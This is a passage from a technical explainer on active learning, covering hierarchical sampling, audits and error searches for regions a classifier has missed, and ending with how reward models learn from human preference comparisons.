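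Dasgupta argues that the framework relieves such concerns because the learner always has an accurate bound on the error of its current labels. For {A,B}, that bound would show that some labels might be wrong. But this selection rule would not query any points there, so the active rule based on L_v is safer.

### The four groups again

The following run uses the active rule and the rough interval, and assumes that a tie between splitting a node and keeping it whole leaves it whole. It begins with an unlucky batch of 42 random labels from the root:

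- 20 from {A,B}, all from A and therefore negative
- 20 from D, all positive
- 2 from C, both from its left half and therefore negative

A random batch of this size has a 12% chance of missing B. It has a 63% chance of containing at least two labels from B, which would be enough to make B a separate cluster immediately.

At the first update, both labels are admissible for the root, with lower limits of 0.42 and 0.38. Keeping the root whole would give an error of 20/42, or 48%. Dividing it into {A,B}, C and D gives an estimated error of zero, so the learner takes this pruning in one step. It doesn't divide {A,B} further, because B has no labels and would have an adjusted error of 1. It now labels {A,B} and C negative, and D positive. These labels are wrong for all of B and the right half of C, which together make up 7.5% of the pool.

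Suppose the next two queries fall in the right half of C and return positive labels. The selection probabilities before the next update are as follows.

| Cluster | Weight | Labels | Upper bound on error | Product | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | 0.50 | 20 negative | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 26% |
| C | 0.05 | 2 negative, 2 positive | 1.00 | 0.0500 | 51% |
| D | 0.45 | 20 positive | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 23% |

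Hierarchical sampling sends about half of its queries to C, which holds only 5% of the pool. Uncertainty sampling would also concentrate on C, but it would send nothing to B until C ran out of points. Hierarchical sampling still sends 26% of its queries to the cluster {A,B}. B makes up a tenth of that cluster, so it gets about 2.6% of all queries, or one in 39. Random sampling would give B one in 20.

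In this run, the rough interval's upper bound on the error of cluster {A,B} is 5%, but the true error is 10%. The 95% binomial limit would have been 14%, which is above the true error. Because the rough bound is too low, the learner queries {A,B} less often than it should, but it does not stop querying it.

At the next update, C splits into a negative left half and a positive right half. Only B is now mislabelled, and the error is 5%, the same as when uncertainty sampling gets stuck with its threshold at 0. Each half of C has a weight of 0.025 and an upper bound of 0.5, which multiply to 0.0125. With C largely settled, the share of queries going to {A,B} rises to 34%, and B's share rises to 3.4%.

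A positive label from {A,B} would change the probabilities quickly. If one of the 20 labels in the table had been positive, the upper bound on the cluster's error would have been 15% instead of 5%, and its share of the queries would have been 51%. With two positives, the bound would have been 22% and the share about 60%. That higher share would last only until the next update. Since every positive in {A,B} comes from B, two would be enough to split the cluster into A and B.

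After C splits, the learner needs about 40 more queries on average to get two labels from B, for a total of about 85. Every example in the pool then has the right label. A threshold classifier trained on these labels would have its threshold between A and B and reach the lowest achievable error, 2.5%. In the earlier example with a pool of 10,000, uncertainty sampling needed about 750 labels to reach that error.

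This comparison favours hierarchical sampling because the tree has a separate node for B and the rough interval makes B's label admissible after only two queries. With the wider intervals from the proof, a learner querying at random would need more than 3,000 queries before B had an admissible label.

### Can a mixed cluster take all the queries?

The rule works least well when one cluster stays mixed however many labels it gets. Suppose C were half positive throughout and no split could separate its classes. Its upper bound would stay a little above 50%, so its product would never fall below 0.025. The product for {A,B} would keep falling as long as its labels agreed, so most queries would go to C.

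Even then, {A,B} would get roughly 140 of the next 1,000 queries if all its labels were still negative, with its share falling from 26% to about 10%. The probability that 140 random draws from {A,B} all miss B is 0.9¹⁴⁰, which is less than one in a million, so the learner would almost certainly find B long before the 1,000 queries ended.

If every cluster eventually looks pure, the query rate for {A,B} stops falling, because the active rule then allocates labels to clusters roughly in proportion to the square root of their weights. When the pruning consists of {A,B}, the two halves of C, and D, {A,B} gets about 42% of queries and B gets about 4.2%, close to the 5% B would get from random sampling.

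In the earlier logistic model, labels from C were enough to raise the learner's confidence about B. In hierarchical sampling, a label from C changes only the counts for C and the nodes below it, so the learner can become more confident about {A,B} only by drawing more random points from {A,B}. This helps protect against missing B because each of those points has a 10% chance of coming from B.

An implementation can lose this protection if it doesn't draw points at random within each cluster. According to its documentation, libact, an open-source library for active learning, draws them at random by default in its version of hierarchical sampling, but the example code uses uncertainty sampling instead. With a boundary near 0, this would pick points from B first, because they are the closest part of {A,B} to the boundary. The learner would discover B quickly, but its label counts would no longer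 represent the cluster. After 20 random negative labels and 20 labels chosen this way, it would estimate that half of {A,B} was positive, when the true share is 10%.

If B were on the far side of A instead, uncertainty sampling within the cluster would choose points from A and leave B for last. Every label would be negative, so the upper bound on the cluster's error would fall towards zero without any queries in B.

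## How well does hierarchical sampling work, and when does it fail?

Dasgupta and Hsu prove that hierarchical sampling labels the pool nearly as well as the best pruning of its cluster tree would, provided the learner draws points at random within each cluster. The result doesn't assume that some model fits the data. It is useful only if the clusters match the labels, because otherwise even the best pruning labels the pool poorly.

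### The guarantee

Take any pruning Q, and let ε(Q) be the share of the pool that would be wrong if every cluster in Q had its true majority label. Choose an η at least as large as ε(Q). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the learner's labelling is at most

(β + 1) ε(Q) + η

once the number of labels is of the order of

(β + 1)/(β − 1) × |Q|/η × log(2ᵈkB|Q|/(ηδ)).

Here |Q| is the number of clusters in Q, d is the depth of its deepest node, k is the number of classes, B is the batch size, and β is the factor in the admissibility test. With β = 2, the error is at most three times that of Q, plus η. Apart from the logarithm, the number of labels grows in proportion to |Q|/η, and the learner doesn't need to know Q.

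In the four-group data, A, B, D and the two halves of C form a pruning of five clusters with no errors, so the learner's error falls below η after on the order of 5/η labels. To rule out mislabeling all of B, which holds 5% of the pool, η must be below 5%. Smaller regions need more labels. In Silcock and Löwe's hate speech data, comments against the omitted groups made up 0.76% of the pool. Even if a tree separated the classes perfectly with 50 clusters, this estimate gives 50/0.0076, or about 6,600 labels, before including the constant and the logarithm. That is six times their budget of 1,100.

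The proof combines four results:

1. With high probability, the confidence intervals hold for every node, every label and every round at once.
2. A cluster's majority label becomes admissible once the cluster's weight exceeds a threshold that shrinks as labels accumulate. The clusters of Q below the threshold weigh at most |Q| times the threshold in total. Keeping this total to a fraction of η takes about |Q|/η labels, which explains that term in the formula.
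3. Where the learner has kept a cluster whole that Q divides, its estimates showed no gain from dividing it. Apart from small clusters, this costs only sampling error.
4. Where the learner has divided a cluster that Q keeps whole, the admissibility test limits the error there to β + 1 times the error of the whole cluster.

The proof holds only if the tree is complete before the first label arrives. Such a tree has about 4ᵐ prunings with m clusters, and each pruning has kᵐ possible labellings with k classes. For 50 clusters and ten classes, this gives about 10⁸⁰ candidates. The number of labels needed to choose reliably from a fixed set of candidates grows with the natural logarithm of the set's size, which is only about 184 here. If the learner could draw its clusters after seeing labels, it could produce any labelling of the pool. A pool of 10,000 examples has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings,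 and the logarithm of that number is about 23,000, so the same argument would require more labels than there are examples in the pool.

### Active selection can lose to random sampling

The theorem applies to the simplest selection rule, which chooses clusters in proportion to their weight. The active rule, which favours clusters with a high upper bound on their error, can do worse.

Dasgupta and Hsu describe a pool divided into two equal clusters. The minority class makes up 5% of the examples in one cluster and 50% in the other. The active rule queries the evenly mixed cluster ten times as often. These extra queries are wasted if every part of that cluster is also evenly mixed, while a further split would remove all the errors from the purer one. Out of 1,100 queries, the purer cluster gets 100, compared with 550 under random sampling.

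The damage is limited because the overall error is 27.5% and no pruning could reduce it below 25%. More generally, the active rule either queries the clusters that still need splitting at least half as often as random sampling would, or has already reached at most twice the error of the pruning used for comparison, apart from sampling error. This guarantee gives a small region little protection. The 2.5-point difference here could be a single group that the learner gets completely wrong, and an error of 27.5% would still satisfy the bound.

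The active rule does best when large clusters near the top of the tree are pure. In an idealised example, each cluster splits in half. An impure cluster has a third of its examples in the minority class, and it always splits into one pure half and one impure half. After d splits, all the remaining errors are therefore in one cluster, which holds 1/2ᵈ of the pool.

A few labels from the mixed cluster are enough to split it again and halve the overall error. Random sampling draws from that cluster half as often after each split, so its error falls only as 1/n, where n is the number of labels. The active rule sends few queries to the pure clusters, so its error falls as 1/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. Reaching an error of 0.01% takes on the order of 100 labels with the active rule, instead of 10,000 with random sampling.

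### Digits, newsgroups and a space shuttle

Dasgupta and Hsu tested the active rule on 10,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The tree had a pruning of 50 clusters with an error of about 12%. Dasgupta reports that the learner needed an average of 400 labels over ten runs to find a pruning at least that good, which is only eight labels per cluster. The tree was based on pixel-by-pixel comparisons of the images, and similarity measures designed for handwriting would probably have given better clusters.

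The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. With ε(Q) and η both at 12%, it guarantees only an error below 48%, so the learner could still get several digits entirely wrong. If Q has a depth of 10, the batch size is one and δ is 5%, the formula gives about 23,000 labels, more than twice the pool, even without its unspecified constant. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of labels grows than for predicting how many a real task will need.

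Dasgupta and Hsu compared hierarchical sampling with random and margin sampling. They trained logistic regression on all the labels that hierarchical sampling had assigned, including the wrong ones, but trained the classifiers for the other two methods only on the queried labels. On 2,000 test images, hierarchical and margin sampling both beat random sampling. Hierarchical sampling led at first, but margin sampling overtook it after slightly more than 2,000 labels.

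Hierarchical sampling led early because it found large, nearly pure clusters and then took few further samples from them. The remaining clusters contained easily confused digits, such as 3, 5 and 8, and random draws locate the boundaries between these inefficiently. Margin sampling even appeared to outperform a classifier trained on all the correct labels, which Dasgupta and Hsu attribute to "fortunate sampling bias". Lewis and Gale had seen something similar in their newswire categories. Hierarchical sampling gives up this possible benefit because it is designed to reproduce the result of training on the whole labelled pool.

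The second set of tests used four pairs of internet newsgroups, with about 1,000 documents per group. Trees built from raw word counts had poor clusters. Dasgupta and Hsu got better clusters by scaling the documents to equal length, giving more weight to distinctive words, or describing each document as a mixture of topics. Both active methods again beat random sampling on all four pairs, and margin sampling again did better than hierarchical sampling later on.

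These averages don't show whether either method missed a region. The test on the Statlog Shuttle data, which has 43,500 examples in seven classes, comes closer because it counts the queries needed to find every class. The smallest class has only about six examples (0.014%). Random sampling needed over 8,000 queries on average, and hierarchical sampling needed 880. Dasgupta and Hsu did not report how many margin sampling would need. Hierarchical sampling saved queries by avoiding clusters that looked pure, which helps only if the rare classes are mostly elsewhere in the tree.

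### What if the rare group is inside a pure-looking cluster?

Suppose a cluster holds half of a very large pool, and all its examples are negative except for a positive group that makes up 0.2% of the cluster. The learner needs 500 random draws from the cluster, on average, to find an example from this group. If it samples randomly from the whole pool, it needs about 1,000 queries, because only about half of them fall in this cluster.

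Now suppose the rest of the pool is a pure cluster with 45% of all examples and a smaller cluster with 5%, which stays evenly mixed however the learner splits it. The mixed cluster then gets most of the queries. Under the rough confidence interval, the active rule takes more than 7,000 queries to make 500 draws from the cluster with the hidden group. The learner will eventually find the group, but it may run out of queries first.

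A single positive label wouldn't correct the error either. The learner must split off the positive examples, which it can do efficiently only if the tree keeps most of them together. If they are scattered among similar negative examples, the learner may have to descend almost to single points. In the worst case, the guarantee is useless because the only pure pruning of a 10,000-example tree has 10,000 clusters.

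Better measures of similarity can improve the tree, as the newsgroup tests showed. Dasgupta and Hsu also suggest using a few labelled examples to guide its construction. But those examples could have the same bias as the seed set. If they all come from known groups, they provide no direct evidence about how to separate an unknown one.

Dasgupta acknowledges that there is "no clean characterization" of when hierarchical sampling beats random sampling, or by how much. Silcock and Löwe did not include it in the hate speech experiment, where discriminative active learning recovered many comments against omitted groups, so we don't know how well hierarchical sampling would recover them.

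### PLAL: a fixed error limit

*PLAL* (Urner, Wulff and Ben-David, 2013) develops a version of hierarchical sampling in which the user sets the permitted error ε in advance. Urner (2013) gives the full analysis in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*. She objects that the original method's label bound depends on the depth of the tree, which is hard to control, and that the method has no guarantee for a classifier trained on the resulting labels.

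PLAL can use a tree that repeatedly cuts the input space in half, one coordinate at a time. The parts are called cells. In a cell k levels below the root, PLAL obtains

(2k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

labels, reusing any it already has. If they all agree, it gives the whole cell that label and never queries there again. If even one differs, it splits the cell. If a cell has too few points, PLAL labels all of them.

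With probability at least 1 − δ, this procedure mislabels at most a fraction ε of the pool. This limit holds even if the cells match the labels badly, because a poor tree then requires more queries rather than causing more errors. The proof requires each input to have one correct label, so it doesn't cover label noise.

On the four-group data, all cells are pure after at most four levels if the first cut is at 0. With ε = 0.6% and δ = 5%, PLAL would need about 7,150 labels for a pool of a million, and no more for a larger one. Uncertainty sampling's delay is 75,000 labels for a pool of a million but only about 750 for a pool of 10,000, so PLAL's caution helps only when the pool is large.

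The choice of 0.6% for ε comes from Urner's answer to her second objection. She proves that if the pool is large enough, a learner that minimises errors on PLAL's labels does at most 4ε worse than it would with the correct labels. The two thresholds that matter in the four-group data differ by 2.5 percentage points, so 4ε must be smaller than that to guarantee that the learner picks the better one.

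PLAL can miss small groups because it never returns to a cell it has declared pure. With ε and δ both at 5%, it queries 144 points in a cell three levels down. Those queries have an 87% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the cell's points. If the queried labels all agree, PLAL permanently mislabels the whole group. Dasgupta and Hsu's active rule would keep sampling the cluster, however rarely.

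Urner also shows when the method saves labels. Her assumption, called Probabilistic Lipschitzness, limits the share of points that have a point of the opposite class within a distance λ. If this share is at most λⁿ, a larger n means that fewer points lie close to the other class. For some model classes, a learner that labels at random needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, and one that uses PLAL needs on the order of

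(1/ε)^((n + 2D)/(n + D)),

where D is the number of dimensions. With n = 2 and ε = 1%, this reduces 10,000 labels to 1,000 in two dimensions, but only to about 9,100 in 100 dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Urner expects better results when high-dimensional data really varies in only a few directions and the tree adapts to them. The experiments she describes used synthetic data, where PLAL's labels gave a nearest-neighbour classifier higher accuracy than an equal number of random labels.

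*Hierarchical Label Queries with Data-Dependent Partitions* (Kpotufe, Urner and Ben-David, 2015) extends the theory to allow for some label noise and for clusters that depend on the data, which brings it closer to trees such as those built with Ward's method.

*Cautious Active Clustering* (2020) builds the hierarchy differently. It estimates the data's density at several scales and discards low-density points at each one, so that the remaining clusters are well separated. This should make the clusters easier to label, but it could also discard a small, sparse group.

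### Clustering modern embeddings

Recent methods often cluster embeddings, the lists of numbers a pretrained model uses to represent images or text. This could help with poor clusters and high dimensions if the embeddings place examples of the same class close together. Most of these methods are designed to choose a good first set of examples to label, before there is a classifier whose uncertainty can guide the queries.

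*From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) clusters embeddings of medical scans to decide which scans an expert should outline. The resulting model reached a Dice score of 0.956, where 1 means that the predicted and true outlines overlap perfectly. Selecting scans at random gave 0.922, and selecting by entropy gave 0.941. Adding uncertainty to the clustering lowered the score to 0.946, while selecting by distance alone gave 0.954. The 0.002 gap between clustering and distance is too small to favour clustering, because the method's scores had a reported spread of 0.007 to 0.02.

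How a method chooses points within a cluster also matters. In *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026), the learner first sorts images into likely classes without labels. Querying the image at the centre of each cluster worked well on photographs of flowers and other datasets with clearly separated clusters. On CIFAR-10 and a set of satellite images, where the clusters overlap, querying the images that the clustering method had assigned with the highest confidence worked better. After eight rounds, the full method had the highest accuracy on six of eight datasets.

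Both rules favour typical images, which is sensible for training a first classifier but risks missing an unusual group inside a cluster. Typical images are not drawn at random, so their labels can't be used to estimate how mixed the cluster is. Dasgupta and Hsu's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to these rules, even if the clusters are better than theirs.

*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) comes closer to finding such groups by querying the texts farthest from the centre of each cluster, because these may be boundary cases or express different viewpoints. It builds the clusters with Ward's method, either once before fine-tuning or before each pass through the training data. Rebuilding the clusters lets them reflect what the model has learned. But if the new embeddings come from the fine-tuned model, the clusters depend on the labels already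 seen, and an early mistake about a group could affect which examples end up in the same cluster.

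## How can one find out that a region has been missed?

Clustering lowers the risk of missing a region but doesn't remove it, so people who train a classifier with active learning still have to decide whether the classifier is fit to use. They normally look at its confidence, its accuracy on labelled examples and its overall score on a test set. All three can look good while the classifier is still wrong across a whole region.

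### Why the usual signs mislead

Rising confidence is weak evidence of progress. In the four-group data, a logistic model with its boundary at 0 and a slope of 2 has an average confidence of 98.1% over the pool. More labels from C steepen the curve, and at a slope of 4 the average rises to 98.6%. The accuracy is 95% in both cases.

A stopping rule based on uncertainty can therefore end the queries too early. Suppose the learner stops once the model gives its predicted label a probability of at least 99% for every example left in a pool of 10,000. With a slope of 2, that probability is at most 73% for any point in C, so the queries continue until C runs out after about 500 labels. The least certain remaining point is then at the near edge of B, where the model gives the wrong label a probability of 99.3%. The learner stops just before the query that would have revealed the mistake. A rule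 that stops after 100 correct predictions in a row would have ended the queries hundreds of labels earlier.

Stopping when performance levels off has the same weakness. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) trained a classifier to find science articles in a newsgroup collection where only about one article in 80 was on science. Uncertainty sampling did well at first, then reached plateaus where further labels brought almost no improvement. It improved again only after using up many uninformative examples, apparently because the model confidently rejected some science articles. Even on the last plateau, when the overall score suggested a very good model, the learner had not explored some groups of science articles.

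That score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If a missed subgroup makes up 5% of the positives and the classifier ranks all of it below every negative, the AUC can still be as high as 0.95.

Accuracy can also be high when a small group has been missed. In *DEUCE*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing the first 128 texts to label. On TREC, which here has six types of question, Core-Set selection produced a seed set with no example of one type. Classifiers trained on Core-Set's choices had an average accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 85.6% for random choices.

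Accuracy on the queried examples does not reveal a missed region, as the four-group run showed, and a separate test set may not reveal one either. Attenberg and Provost worked on keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages, which are so rare that people often filter the web by selected phrases before labelling. Such a filter is more likely to pick up some kinds of objectionable page than others. If the test pages are chosen with the same filter, they leave out the same kinds of page as the training data.

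### Why calculation alone can't settle it

Practical text classification often involves both learnable and unlearnable classes. Schütze and colleagues gave evidence that no general and efficient method can both reduce the bias of an actively learned training set and correctly identify which classes the classifier has learned. They also described several scenarios where active learning can still succeed. According to Guo and colleagues, Schütze's group recommended making more use of domain knowledge.

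A variation on the four-group example shows why some outside information is necessary. Suppose a second pool has the same points and labels, except that B is negative. Only a label from B can distinguish the two pools, so a learner with seeds from A and D that queries only in C gets identical labels from both. Any check that uses only the inputs and these labels must give the same result for both pools, but a threshold at 0 has an error of 5% in the original pool and zero in the other.

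Random sampling will eventually provide that label, whatever the data look like, but it may be inefficient.

### What does a random audit cost?

In a random audit, people label examples drawn at random from the whole pool and compare the labels with the model's predictions. If a region holds a share p of a large pool, n random labels all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one example from the region, the audit needs

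n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

labels, which is roughly 3/p. The number doesn't grow with the pool. The table gives it for three sizes of region, including the 0.76% of the pool that the omitted groups made up in the hate speech study.

| Region's share of the pool | Labels for a 95% chance of one example | Labels for a 95% chance of two examples | Average queries to the first example if 10% are random |
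|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 200 |
| 0.76% | 393 | 623 | about 1,320 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 10,000 |

One surprising label may not be convincing. If annotators mislabel 2% of examples, an audit of 59 will contain about one false label on average. Two confident errors that resemble each other are better evidence of a missed region, but requiring two increases the number of labels the audit needs by more than half.

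Auditing only the confident predictions can save labels. In the four-group data, the points that the model classifies as negative with over 99% confidence are exactly those in A and B. B makes up a tenth of them, so 29 labels are enough instead of 59. This saves almost no labels when nearly the whole pool has the same confident prediction, as is likely when the target class is rare.

One can also spread the audit over the training run by choosing a share ε of the queries at random. Finding the first example from the region then takes 1/(εp) queries on average, and the last column of the table shows this number for ε = 10%. For B it is 200 queries, regardless of pool size. Without random queries, it took about 500 in a pool of 10,000 and would take about 50,000 in a pool of a million.

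Discovering B isn't enough to correct the classifier. In a large pool with ε = 10%, about 0.5% of the labels come from B and 45% from the left half of C, so a learner that minimises errors on all its labels keeps its threshold at 0. The random labels are more informative on their own, because the model gets about 5% of them wrong, while its average confidence of 98.1% implies an error rate of only 1.9%.

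*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found a similar conflict by simulating a person who labels documents from scratch. Sampling strategies improved the classifier at different rates, but there was a trade-off between improving it and estimating its performance without bias. A team that wants both therefore has to reserve some of its labeling budget for randomly chosen documents.

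### Can people find errors by trying to defeat the model?

For very rare classes, even a modest audit takes a lot of work. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, discusses a classifier for hate speech, which the paper puts at under 0.1% of web pages. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of the pages in each class correctly. People would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had labeled harmless, and they would find about 1,000 false alarms along the way.

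The three researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for the classifier's mistakes.

1. A worker searches the web for a particular kind of error, such as a hateful page that the classifier considers harmless.
2. The system immediately shows the classifier's verdict on the page, and the worker decides whether to submit it as an error.
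3. Trusted judges label the submitted page.
4. If the classifier was wrong, the worker receives a bonus that increases with its confidence, up to 50 cents.

In earlier versions, workers could submit mistakes in either direction. They mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find but were the wrong kind of error. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and always disputing the verdict.

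The workers found errors at a higher rate than the usual quality check, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the inspected pages. For a second classifier that detected adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that workers found, while most errors from the usual check were near the decision boundary.

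These percentages probably overstate the effort saved. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so they could drop pages it got right. Finding a page also takes longer than judging one.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had merely found oddities. They trained a new model only on errors the workers had found, holding some back to test it. The model did well on those, so the errors had patterns in common. It did poorly on errors found by the usual check, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the ones the workers had found. The two methods therefore seem to uncover different parts of the input space.

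This approach is limited to what workers think to look for and can retrieve. What they find doesn't show how common an error is, and finding nothing doesn't show that the classifier is safe. The approach also requires material that workers can search, which rules out many private archives.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a later public challenge, held in 2020, that used the same idea. Participants earned rewards for finding photographs that image classifiers got wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. It approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to find a case that contradicts it. This could point them to cases they wouldn't have thought of unaided.

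### Searching the confident predictions

A search can also be automatic, with people only providing labels. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. The model learns to distinguish them by colour, so it confidently classifies a white dog as a cat. Their method looks for such errors in a finished model, without access to its training data.

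The user first chooses a critical class, for which false positives have serious consequences. The method then collects every example that the model assigns to this class with confidence above 0.65, and groups examples with similar features and confidence. A short rule describes each group, for example that its images contain certain patches.

Next, a bandit algorithm decides which group to sample. It queries one random example from each group, then repeatedly chooses the group with the highest value of

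average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of queries in that group and N is the total. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the label. The formula here leaves out a correction for groups that are running out of examples.

The square root term raises the scores of groups with few queries. Suppose there are two groups and labels are free. After 100 queries, one group has had no errors in 10 queries and the other has had 45 in 90. Their scores are 0 + 0.96 = 0.96 and 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, so the next query goes to the group without errors, since a few correct predictions aren't enough to rule it out.

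On a collection of cat and dog photographs, the method earned more reward than random sampling or querying the least certain predictions. It even beat querying the examples farthest from the training data, which requires access to that data. It sampled the groups of brown dogs and white chihuahuas more often than the group of white cats. This was the right allocation because the training data included white cats but no brown or white dogs.

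The test conditions favoured the method. In three of the four datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the blind spots by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The budget was 20% of the examples being searched, whereas Silcock and Löwe's learner queried about 3% of its pool. A threshold of 0.65 also includes many errors the model made with only mild confidence.

The method assumes that confident errors are concentrated in certain parts of the input space and that the available features can distinguish those parts. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without informative features, no algorithm could do better than a blind search. The method also searches only the inputs that the model assigns to a chosen critical class, so a search among comments flagged as hate speech would never find the hateful comments that the classifier confidently labels harmless.

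The algorithm also gets the same reward for another near-identical error as for the first error in a new region, so it can use up its budget on one blind spot and miss another. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, report that most of the first five errors an ideal bandit policy would find in the cat and dog photographs were mackerel tabbies near a cage.

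Bansal and Weld instead score a search by how well the errors it finds represent the whole set of confident predictions. For each example in the set, they multiply its similarity to the nearest known error by the model's confidence, then add up the results. Suppose 100 examples each have a confidence of 1 and a similarity of 0.90 to a known error. Finding another error that raises these similarities to 0.95 adds 5 to the score. Finding the first error in an unexplored region of 100 such examples, each with a similarity of 0.90 to that error, adds 90.

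Their algorithm queries the example with the largest expected gain, based on the estimated chance of an error in its cluster. It outperformed bandit methods on the same four classification tasks, but it was designed to increase the score used in that comparison. Because the total gain grows with the number of nearby examples, a very small region still adds little, and the algorithm may leave it until last.

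### Asking people to search for a class

Attenberg and Provost also studied what they call guided learning, in which people search for examples of each class instead of labelling what the learner selects. A single example found this way can save many queries. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 points on a line, and the only positives are ten consecutive points. Random labelling takes roughly 1,000 queries to find a positive. Once the learner has one, a binary search locates each end of the positive stretch with at most 14 queries.

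In tests on six text collections with 20 to 200 negatives for every positive, guided learning improved the classifier much faster per example than uncertainty sampling did. In a separate test with 10,000 negatives for every positive, uncertainty sampling couldn't reliably find any positives in 10,000 queries.

The comparison changes if searching costs more than labelling. On the newsgroup collection, the two methods performed about equally well for the same money when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In Attenberg and Provost's commercial work, finding several hundred pages from a rare class cost only about twice as much per page as labelling.

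At the eightfold cost, combining search with uncertainty sampling worked better than either method alone. People searched until the gain in estimated accuracy per unit of cost fell below a threshold, and then the learner switched to uncertainty sampling. But the accuracy estimate came from the examples already collected, so the switch could happen before anyone had found a missing subgroup.

Attenberg and Provost also simulated the search in their experiments by drawing examples at random from each class, so each subgroup appeared, on average, in proportion to its size. Real searchers are more likely to find familiar kinds of example, as Silcock and Löwe's search for articles on contraception illustrates. The results therefore show the value of having examples from all parts of a class, but not that people can find them. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this limitation and propose tools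 that steer searchers away from the kinds of example the model already recognises.

*Tradeoffs in sampling and search* reports a similar benefit, also in a simulation, from searching documents by text early in labelling. The search found positive documents without harming the classifier's performance on new documents, particularly when positives were rare.

### Can a better seed set prevent the miss?

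The formula for a random audit also gives the size needed for a random seed set, such as 59 seeds for a region with 5% of the pool. Smaller seed sets are risky even when the classes are common. *Exploration Techniques in Active Learning in Classification* (Kuchling, 2024) gives an example using the Iris data, which describe 150 flowers from three equally common species. After three random labels and eight uncertainty queries, the learner still had no example of one species and classified that species' flowers as another with certainty. Three randomly chosen flowers leave out at least one species 77% of the time.

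Kuchling tested several ways of exploring before uncertainty sampling begins. Most generate an artificial point, often in a part of the input space with few labels, and query the real example closest to it. He also introduced a "fake class" technique, which trains the classifier with the artificial point as the only member of an invented class. The learner then queries the real example most likely to belong to that class.

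On a dataset of dry bean measurements, one exploration method found only 63% of the classes after 50 queries when it used the closest real example, but all of them with the fake class. Random selection from the pool found 99%. The advantage over random selection was larger on a dataset about yeast proteins, where the best method with a fake class found 90% of the classes in 50 queries and random selection found 74%.

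The technique partly depends on the classifier's confidence, which is unreliable in a missed region. Kuchling notes that the technique avoids examples that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class, even if they are close to the artificial point. This prevents wasted queries when the classifier is right, but it could steer the learner away from a missed region. On the real datasets, the new exploration methods did not improve accuracy significantly over established ones. Kuchling didn't test whether they helped the uncertainty sampling that would normally follow.

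DEUCE, a method by Guo and colleagues, uses a pretrained language model to choose seeds. The model represents each text's meaning and estimates its class. DEUCE links texts that are similar in either respect and builds several candidate seed sets from texts far apart in this network. It then picks the set with the most uncertainty.

On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 equally large classes, training on 128 labeled texts chosen by DEUCE gave 97.3% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for texts chosen at random. On TREC, where the classes are unequal, the figures were 92.1% and 85.6%. Choosing the texts with the highest entropy gave only 47.5% on DBpedia, and the seed set missed at least one class, which would happen with a random set of 128 only about once in 1,000 tries. Choosing by uncertainty before there are any labels can therefore be much worse than choosing at random.

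DEUCE needs the class names in advance, which limits its protection against unknown groups. It can look for sports articles if "sports" is on the list, but it has no such guide to a subgroup that nobody has named. Differences in meaning may still bring some of that subgroup's texts into the seed set. Guo and colleagues measured class balance and the overall variety of the texts, but not whether the seeds covered the subgroups within each class.

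## What corresponds to a missed region when a reward model learns from comparisons?

Every learner described so far sorts examples into classes, but some goals don't fit into classes. People can recognise a good backflip, but few could write a formula for one, and it is often easier for them to say which of two attempts is better. A reward model learns from such judgements to score any behaviour. A policy, the system that acts, then learns to behave in ways that score highly.

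A reward model can be confidently wrong about behaviours that nobody was asked to compare, much as a classifier can be about a cluster with no labels. But training a policy on the reward model's scores changes how often those behaviours occur, so the same error can do far more damage or stay hidden for longer.

### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a system with three processes that run side by side.

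1. The policy acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the judgements so far.

The third process needs a link between rewards and judgements. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

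P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A reward difference of 4 corresponds to about 700 Elo points.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two behaviours' rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is the same as logistic regression on the differences between the two behaviours' features. Each pair is one example, labelled by which behaviour was preferred.

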